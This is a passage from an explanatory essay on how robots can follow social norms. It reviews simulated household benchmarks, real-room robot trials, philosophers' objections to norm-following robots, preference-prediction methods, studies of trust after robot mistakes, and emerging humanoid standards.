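Finally, in LUDIUS the considerate act is often the task itself, such as working out which bowl Margaret means, and someone has usually just said something that calls for a response. In NormAct, by contrast, the model can follow all its instructions and still be rude. A robot waiter will meet both kinds of situation. Running NormAct's scenes without hints on the newest models would show how much of the difference comes from the models. Until someone does that, 24.7% is best read as a result for models from the first half of 2026, and 83.5% as a result for a robot whose household has told it a lot.

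### Robots in real rooms

Trials with physical robots are much smaller. In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning*, Abbo, Lenaerts and Belpaeme (2026) connected GPT-4o to a small wheeled robot that stood in for a vacuum cleaner in a real living room. The robot put off cleaning because of the noise when someone was watching television on the sofa, but started when someone was looking at a phone with nothing playing. It also held off around a dog, which it might have hurt or frightened.

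The model made sensible decisions here, although it did very badly in LUDIUS. But the robot only had to decide whether to clean, and it was instructed to respect the homeowner's values. This supports the earlier argument for giving a robot a narrow job. The trial shows that such a robot can get this right, but the researchers only describe what they observed and report no success rate, so we don't know how often it does.

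An earlier trial, *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), went worse. Six models from that year controlled a similar robot that delivered butter. In one task, the person who wanted the butter had moved, and the robot had to notice and ask where they were. The models failed all 30 attempts, while people steering the same robot remotely always succeeded. In another task, the robot had to wait until someone confirmed taking the butter. The models waited in 10% of attempts, while two of the three people did. Grok 4 announced the delivery and left for its charger six seconds later. The models are old by now, and each tried each task only five times, but a human waiter would be unlikely to make either mistake.

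Robots that only talk can also miss what people are doing. *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents about 400 videos of people with a tabletop robot, many of them filmed in homes and dormitories. In one, the robot asks whether the user is ready, the user leaves the room, and the robot carries on with face recognition. Eighteen models did substantially worse than people at finding and explaining the robot's social mistakes in such recordings. A robot that can't recognize its mistakes will have trouble apologizing for or learning from them.

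### What happens while the robot is thinking

Most of the simulated tests also give the robot unlimited time to think. In LUDIUS, the clock stops while the model works out what to do. *HomeLoop* (2026), another simulated test of household robots, also pauses the simulation. Anthropic did the same when it tested models that controlled simulated machines directly, explaining that many attempts would otherwise have failed simply because the models reacted too slowly.

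Most LUDIUS episodes last two to four simulated minutes. If a model gave 40 commands and took three seconds to choose each one, the choices alone would take two minutes. By then the crying guest might have paid someone else and left. Abbo and colleagues tried models that reason at length before answering but rejected them because of the delay. Faster models will help, but a robot may also need quick default responses for the first few seconds, such as stopping a short distance from the table while it works out what is wrong.

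Simulations also simplify what the robot sees and hears. NormAct gave its models still pictures with numbered objects. In LUDIUS, the robot sees in every direction, software labels the faces it recognizes, and the robot receives each spoken sentence with the speaker's name after the speaker finishes. A real robot has to separate voices in a noisy restaurant, and it may have its back to a guest when she puts down her fork. A model can also make a bad decision when it has a good view. In HomeLoop, the highest-scoring model got a picture of a tipped-over can, presumably the source of the spilled water, but still shut off the water supply.

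People's reactions are the hardest thing to simulate. In a sample of LUDIUS runs, 84% of the residents' responses were prewritten lines, which tend to make the resident's wishes clear. Real people often hide their annoyance, and models may not detect it. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026), language models rated conversations from the robot's point of view. The models judged people's engagement fairly well but consistently misjudged how comfortable people felt and how strange they found the robot. The same pattern appeared in live conversations with a small humanoid, although only two people took part.

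Real households also change their plans. In *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), a robot spent four days in each of several homes, reminding families of their routines. At least five families departed from their usual schedule in that time. One man worked from home with sensitive client information, so he switched the robot to privacy mode during the day, and the robot did not have to recognize the need for privacy itself.

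Mistakes also add up in a real home. LUDIUS has about 18 scored episodes per simulated day, and even the best model fails about three of them. An ordinary day may contain fewer difficult moments, since the researchers designed the episodes to be difficult. But each episode begins with a history in which the robot has made no mistakes. A family whose robot revealed a secret on Monday would probably tell it less on Tuesday, so it would have less information to act on.

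## Whose rules a robot should follow, and whether it is bound by the same ones

Tests such as NormAct and LUDIUS count a robot as successful when it follows a norm. But some norms are unfair, out of date or secretly unpopular, and a robot that learned a community's norms perfectly would uphold those too. Two philosophers have made this case by listing seven problems with robots that comply with norms.

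One of their examples is a robot receptionist. A company in western Europe asks people who work in the service industry, or study it, what receptionists should do. Most of these people are Christian or not religious, and they expect visitors to take off sunglasses and scarves that hide the face. The company programs the robot to ask for this politely, and most visitors do it without a thought. Then a Muslim woman in a face veil comes in. The robot asks her to uncover her face, and she may well feel that the company has insulted her. (The philosophers mention the hijab, but that normally leaves the face uncovered, so the example fits a niqab better.)

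The company consulted people who knew the job, those people described a real norm, and the robot applied it correctly, so nobody made an obvious mistake. Averaging visitors' reactions probably wouldn't reveal the problem either. If 995 of 1,000 visitors rate the request 8 out of 10 and the other five rate it 0, the average is still 7.96.

The same reception desk can illustrate all seven troubles:

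| Trouble | What goes wrong | At the reception desk |
|---|---|---|
| Norm bias | The people choosing the norms overlook groups with different ones | The robot asks a woman to remove her veil |
| Paternalism | Someone decides what is good for others and makes them go along with it | The robot ignores visitors who swear |
| Tyranny of the majority | A vote lets 51% overrule 49% | Staff narrowly vote for the robot to shake every visitor's hand |
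| Pluralistic ignorance | Most people privately dislike a norm but think everyone else supports it | Staff tell the designers that ties matter, though most of them hate ties |
| Paths of least resistance | People keep following a norm they have rejected, because changing takes effort | Staff who believe in equality still give the robot that greets people a woman's voice and the one that gives orders a man's |
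| Outdated norms | People drop a norm and the robot keeps it | The robot offers its hand in the spring of 2020 |
| Norm change caused by robots | People adapt their manners to the machine | Visitors get used to barking commands and do it to human receptionists too |

Human receptionists cause most of these problems too, but they differ from each other, whereas a company can copy one biased list of norms into thousands of robots. The philosophers also argue that a robot can make an unpopular norm look popular. Suppose 10 of the 20 people in an office wear ties, and the company adds 10 robots that wear them too. Now 20 of the 30 wear ties, and someone who hates them has even more reason to keep quiet. This effect depends on people counting robots as members of the group, which they may not.

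These problems also make it hard to find a good way to choose norms. Letting experts choose risks paternalism, and letting users vote risks a tyranny of the majority. A robot that learns by watching people picks up norms they follow only because they think everyone else approves. A company can't avoid the choice by leaving norms out, since a robot that lets visitors keep their faces covered is also following somebody's idea of good manners. The philosophers recommend focus groups that ask whether people really endorse a norm and that include people from minorities, such as a woman in a niqab who could have warned the company about its robot receptionist.

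### Correcting, asking and declining

One reply is that a robot's norms can be revised. Malle and colleagues' robots would start with a basic set and let people correct it. But this relies on offended people complaining, and the woman at the reception desk might leave without saying anything. A robot that updates its norms also has to decide when a violation is the start of a new norm. When the first employee came to work in jeans, others could reasonably have thought he had misjudged the dress code. Changing the rule immediately in such cases would often be a mistake, but a robot that waited until half the office wore jeans would be late to adopt the new norm.

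A robot can also ask, or decline to act. At the desk, asking "Could you uncover your face?" would work badly, but the robot could ask how the visitor would like to prove who she is. It could also follow norms itself without enforcing them on others. If the company has no need to see faces, the robot can say good morning. This removes most of the paternalism, although enforcing a norm is sometimes the robot's job, as it would be for a cinema usher. Declining an owner's instructions is harder to justify. If a robot refused to serve the men of a family before the women, its makers would be imposing their values on that family, however good those values are.

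People may not mind machines enforcing norms in general. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) used two economic games to study how people judge language models that make decisions for someone else. People applied different norms to a machine splitting resources, but they didn't object to machines enforcing the norms. But an economic game is very different from a request to take off a veil, and these machines had no bodies.

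Arnold and Scheutz (2022), in *Extended Norms*, argue that engineers shouldn't expect to fit all the guidance inside the robot. They build on the philosophical idea of the "extended mind", that things outside the head, such as a notebook, can be part of a person's thinking. They propose that people and machines work out together which norms apply and what those norms require. At the reception desk, the guidance might come partly from the robot's list, partly from a sign about security checks, and partly from a colleague who offers to check the visitor's identity in private. The robot would mainly have to say what it was about to do early enough for someone to step in. This is a sensible way to handle unforeseen cases, but it requires an attentive person nearby, and companies often buy robot receptionists to save on staff.

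### One robot, several opinions

Even people from the same culture, in the same living room, can disagree about what a robot should do. Most systems that predict whether an action is appropriate learn from average ratings, so they give everyone the same answer. *StARS* (Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts how each person will rate a robot's action, using that person's other ratings and those of people with similar tastes. It borrows this method from the recommender systems that suggest films.

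In a simplified version, every person, scene and action gets a number, and the system multiplies the three and adds the result to a starting score. Suppose the starting score is 4, vacuuming has the number −1.5, and a scene with someone reading has the number 1. Ana hates noise, so her number is 2, while Ben's is 0.5. The predicted score for vacuuming is then 4 − (2 × 1 × 1.5) = 1 for Ana and 4 − (0.5 × 1 × 1.5) = 3.25 for Ben. The real system uses a list of numbers for each person, scene and action. It works these out from the ratings, so they may not represent anything as clear as noise. It also adds a part that is the same for everyone, which helps when a person has given few ratings, and it corrects for people who rate everything high or low.

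The researchers tested this on ratings from 444 people, who each judged about 21 scenes in simulated living rooms. The robot's possible tasks included mopping, carrying warm food and starting a conversation. Without information about the rater, predictions from the best of five models correlated with the real ratings at 0.31. Adding StARS raised this to 0.57 and cut the typical error by 13%. The share of variation the model explained rose from roughly 10% to 32%, and the other four models improved by similar amounts. In a second collection, where 12 people had judged how robots move around others, the best correlation rose only from 0.92 to 0.94, because the models already predicted those ratings well without information about the rater.

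A good part of the apparent noise in ratings of manners comes from stable differences between people. Learning those differences improves predictions, but some of that gain may be of little use to a robot. Knowing that Ben gives high scores to everything makes his ratings easier to predict, but it hardly changes which action he would like best. The researchers also chose which ratings to hold back for testing at random, so the system had usually seen other ratings by the same person. A robot waiter would have no ratings from a guest who has just walked in. Ozbey and colleagues suggest that a physical robot could learn from corrections and interruptions instead, but they leave that for future work.

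StARS also doesn't settle what to do when people disagree. In the researchers' own example, one person thinks a robot should serve food, and another finds this unsafe around an animal or children. Suppose the system predicts these scores from 0 to 10:

| Action | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the soup to the sofa | 9 | 8 | 1 | **6** | 1 |
| Leave the soup on the sideboard | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | **4** |

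A robot that maximizes the average carries the soup to the sofa. One that avoids upsetting anybody leaves it on the sideboard, but that rule lets the fussiest guest overrule the others. A human host would want to know why Carla objects. If she has noticed that the dog is lying in the way, her opinion should count for more than the other two together. If it isn't her house and she just finds robots tacky, her opinion probably shouldn't count for that much.

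### Whether a robot has to queue

Even when everyone agrees on a norm, they may think it applies only to people. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) takes the usual view among engineers. It advises that robots follow the norms for sharing space, and adds that these norms may apply to more than humans. But people seem to expect a robot to be more deferential than a person.

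In *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) ran an online simulation in which 335 people each waited with a humanoid delivery robot for an elevator that had room for only one of them. The researchers first described the robot as either submissive or assertive. It then asked or ordered the person to let it go first, and either went in or waited for the next ride. People accepted the robot less if it went in first or gave an order. When it asked politely, most people let it go first, but only if the researchers had described it as assertive.

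These participants did not see a human courier do the same thing, a comparison the researchers left for a follow-up. But Babel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people gave way to a robot less often than to a human, and were less willing to help a robot even when they considered its task more urgent. A robot that copied the human rule of first come, first served would therefore annoy some people even when it applied the rule correctly.

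There is a good argument for letting the robot keep its place in line anyway. If it is buying medicine for a woman who can't leave her bed, pushing in front of it is much like pushing in front of her. The argument is weaker if a rich man has sent ten robots to stand in ten lines. Other people in line usually can't tell these cases apart, so they may need to see whom the robot is working for.

Giving up a seat is simpler, because a robot doesn't get tired. It should mostly avoid taking a seat that anyone else might want, unless it is likely to fall over on a moving bus. Whether it should stand during a ceremony is less clear. The robot that led the wedding in Tokyo stayed bolted to its chair when the bride came in, and the guests had no reason to take this as disrespect. But if a robot that can stand sits through a national anthem beside its owner, people might blame the owner. Standing is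 probably safer, as long as the robot doesn't block anyone's view.

Whether a robot may enter a bedroom depends on what people take the robot to be. Many would let a robot vacuum cleaner into a bedroom they would keep a guest out of, but a humanoid with cameras and perhaps a remote operator is harder to classify. NormAct judged its robot by the standards for a human guest, which may be too strict for a machine that cleans the bedroom every week. A survey of owners wouldn't necessarily settle this. *A Taxonomy of Privacy Constructs for Privacy-Sensitive Robotics* (2017) notes that people are so bad at acting on their privacy preferences that researchers measure attitudes and behavior separately. A robot could ask the first time it reaches each bedroom door and remember the answer.

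People also disagree about whether a robot has duties outside its job. *More than just a Tool* (2024) describes interviews with 12 people about delivery robots that help others on the street. Half were open to the robot having a social role, but seven thought it should do only its job or at least put its job first, so the two groups overlapped.

### The same act by a person and a machine

Experiments that compare people with machines give mixed results. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) cites a study in which people trusted a robot more when it approached quickly, but a human more when the human approached slowly. The fast robot may simply have been easier to notice. If the finding holds up, a robot that learned to approach people by copying humans would learn the wrong speed.

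Children may make less of a distinction. In *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 36 Chinese preschoolers saw humans and robots either follow or break rules about waiting in line, offering a seat and disposing of trash. The children then decided whether to divert a vehicle from one group toward another, and rated how appropriate their choice was. Their ratings were similar for humans and robots. In a second study, about moral behavior, children considered it more appropriate to save a badly behaved human than a badly behaved robot. This suggests that children hold robots to the same conventions but value human lives more. However, the difference between the two studies wasn't statistically significant, and rating a rescue is a very indirect measure of how children judge a robot that pushes into a line.

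In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), adults also applied nearly the same norms whether or not the researchers had labeled a member of their group as an AI. Participants reported how much they expected others to contribute to the group and how much they thought others expected of them. But they saw only the group's combined contributions, so they couldn't tell what the supposed AI had done, whereas people at an elevator can see who went in first.

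On this evidence, designers can't assume that a human norm applies unchanged to robots. They need to test it with a robot, and ideally with a person doing the same thing for comparison.

### When the robot gets it wrong

Any robot will sometimes break a norm that applies to it, and people may then blame its character rather than its software. Edwards and Edwards (2022), in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots*, found that people inferred a speaker's underlying attitudes from what the speaker said, whether it was a human or a robot.

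Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, studied how such mistakes affect trust. They used the robot Pepper, which a hidden operator controlled, according to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*. Fifty men each talked with Pepper for about two and a half hours. It made eye contact, gestured and nodded with half of them, and said the same things to the rest without moving.

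Each session had three rounds. In each round, Pepper chatted with the man for four minutes, argued for a different desert-island survival item from the one he had picked, and criticized his ranking of five paintings. The man could then change his mind. In the third round, Pepper began to interrupt, make irrelevant remarks, give illogical reasons and ask him to repeat himself. The researchers recorded activity at the front of the brain, measured the hormone oxytocin in saliva samples, asked about trust, and counted how often the men followed Pepper's advice.

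The mistakes reduced trust in both versions of the robot and cut its influence on the men's decisions by more than half. The expressive robot's mistakes also triggered more activity in brain regions involved in thinking about other minds. Men with higher oxytocin during these mistakes trusted the robot less, although people often call it the bonding hormone. Topoglu and colleagues suggest that oxytocin made the men more alert to broken norms.

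The finding about trust is the most useful for designers and the most solid. The hormone results are shakier because the analysis linking brain activity to oxytocin, trust and behavior was exploratory. The mistakes also came in the last round, when the men may have been tired, and further checks that varied the order gave only small support for the hormone pattern. The researchers conclude that expressiveness can make errors especially damaging. But in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (2026), four of them write that errors hurt trust and influence whether or not the robot is expressive, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains processed the errors. So it is clear that a robot should be reliable before it is charming, but less clear how much more damage errors do when the robot is charming.

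Pepper's scripted mistakes were realistic. *Trouble and Repair in Child–Robot Interaction* examined what went wrong when primary school children taught a robot in their classroom. In 41% of cases, the robot actively broke a social norm. Of these violations, 44% were irrelevant comments and 33% were interruptions. Once, when a child was explaining that they needed to try again, the robot replied that it knew 7 + 3 = 10.

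People react differently to different violations. In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, 80 people played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a robot that cheated, cursed, insulted them or, in the control group, just stretched its hand. All three violations provoked strong emotions, but people talked to the robot more only after it cheated. They may have wanted to argue about the score, which the robot could correct, unlike an insult.

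People normally apologize after a mistake, and a robot can do most of what an apology does without claiming to feel sorry. If it puts the bill in front of a crying guest, it can say, "This was a bad moment. I'll bring it later," and take the bill away. Saying "I feel terrible" would raise the same problem of sincerity as offering condolences at a funeral. The robot can keep a promise like "It won't happen again" only if its software stores the correction, and many systems don't retain a conversation after it ends. Before any of this, the robot has to recognize its mistake, and language models are still worse at that than people.

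There is less evidence on whether such repairs work than on the damage that mistakes do. For example, the men's sessions with Pepper ended with the faulty round, so they can't show whether an apology would have restored any trust.

### Who is writing the rules down

Several groups are drafting standards for humanoids, mostly for safety. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is preparing ISO 25785-1. It should cover risk assessment, safe operation and working alongside people, according to Werner in *Global Initiative Plans ISO Safety Standards for Humanoid Robots*.

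*A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards*, a 2025 report by a study group at the engineering association IEEE, is broader and has a long chapter on interaction with people. The group has more than 60 members, according to The Robot Report. Its chair, Aaron Prather, describes the report in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* as a roadmap for later standards, not a standard itself. According to Rocking Robots' *IEEE report calls for new standards to safely integrate humanoid robots*, the group wants a robot's appearance to match its abilities. It also wants people to be able to interrupt anything a robot does, which would have helped the staff in Cupertino when their robot wouldn't stop dancing.

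HRI4Humanoids, the working group whose survey includes voice volume, comes closest to writing down manners. It plans standard terms and technical specifications for seven kinds of behavior: distance, touch, gaze, pointing, body movement, sound and timing. These cover much of what a robot needs in a cinema or on a beach. None covers clothes, the order of a ritual or the rules of play. A robot also can't use a specification for gaze to work out whether a woman who is crying wants anyone to notice.

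Even agreeing on terms will take work. In *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions*, Thompson, Candon and Vázquez (2025) examined 58 robotics papers that relied on the term "social context" and found that only four defined it. One of the four defined it as the positions and speeds of the other agents, which would not distinguish a funeral from a wedding if people sat still in the same places at both. HRI4Humanoids is also asking experts whether they accept ISO's definition of a humanoid, which requires "looking and moving like a human" and might exclude a robot with a head and two arms on a wheeled base.

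Two other IEEE projects deal with robots' effects on the people around them. IEEE's *Call for Participation* invites experts to help write a recommended practice on building compliance into the design of socially assistive robots. The other, *Recommended Practice for Safety and Trust in Relationships in Human-Robot Interaction*, covers robots that spend a long time with families and children. Its list of risks includes emotional dependency and "normative shaping", which is similar to the philosophers' worry that people will adapt their manners to machines. IEEE approved this second project in June 2026, and the working group has not yet published a standard.
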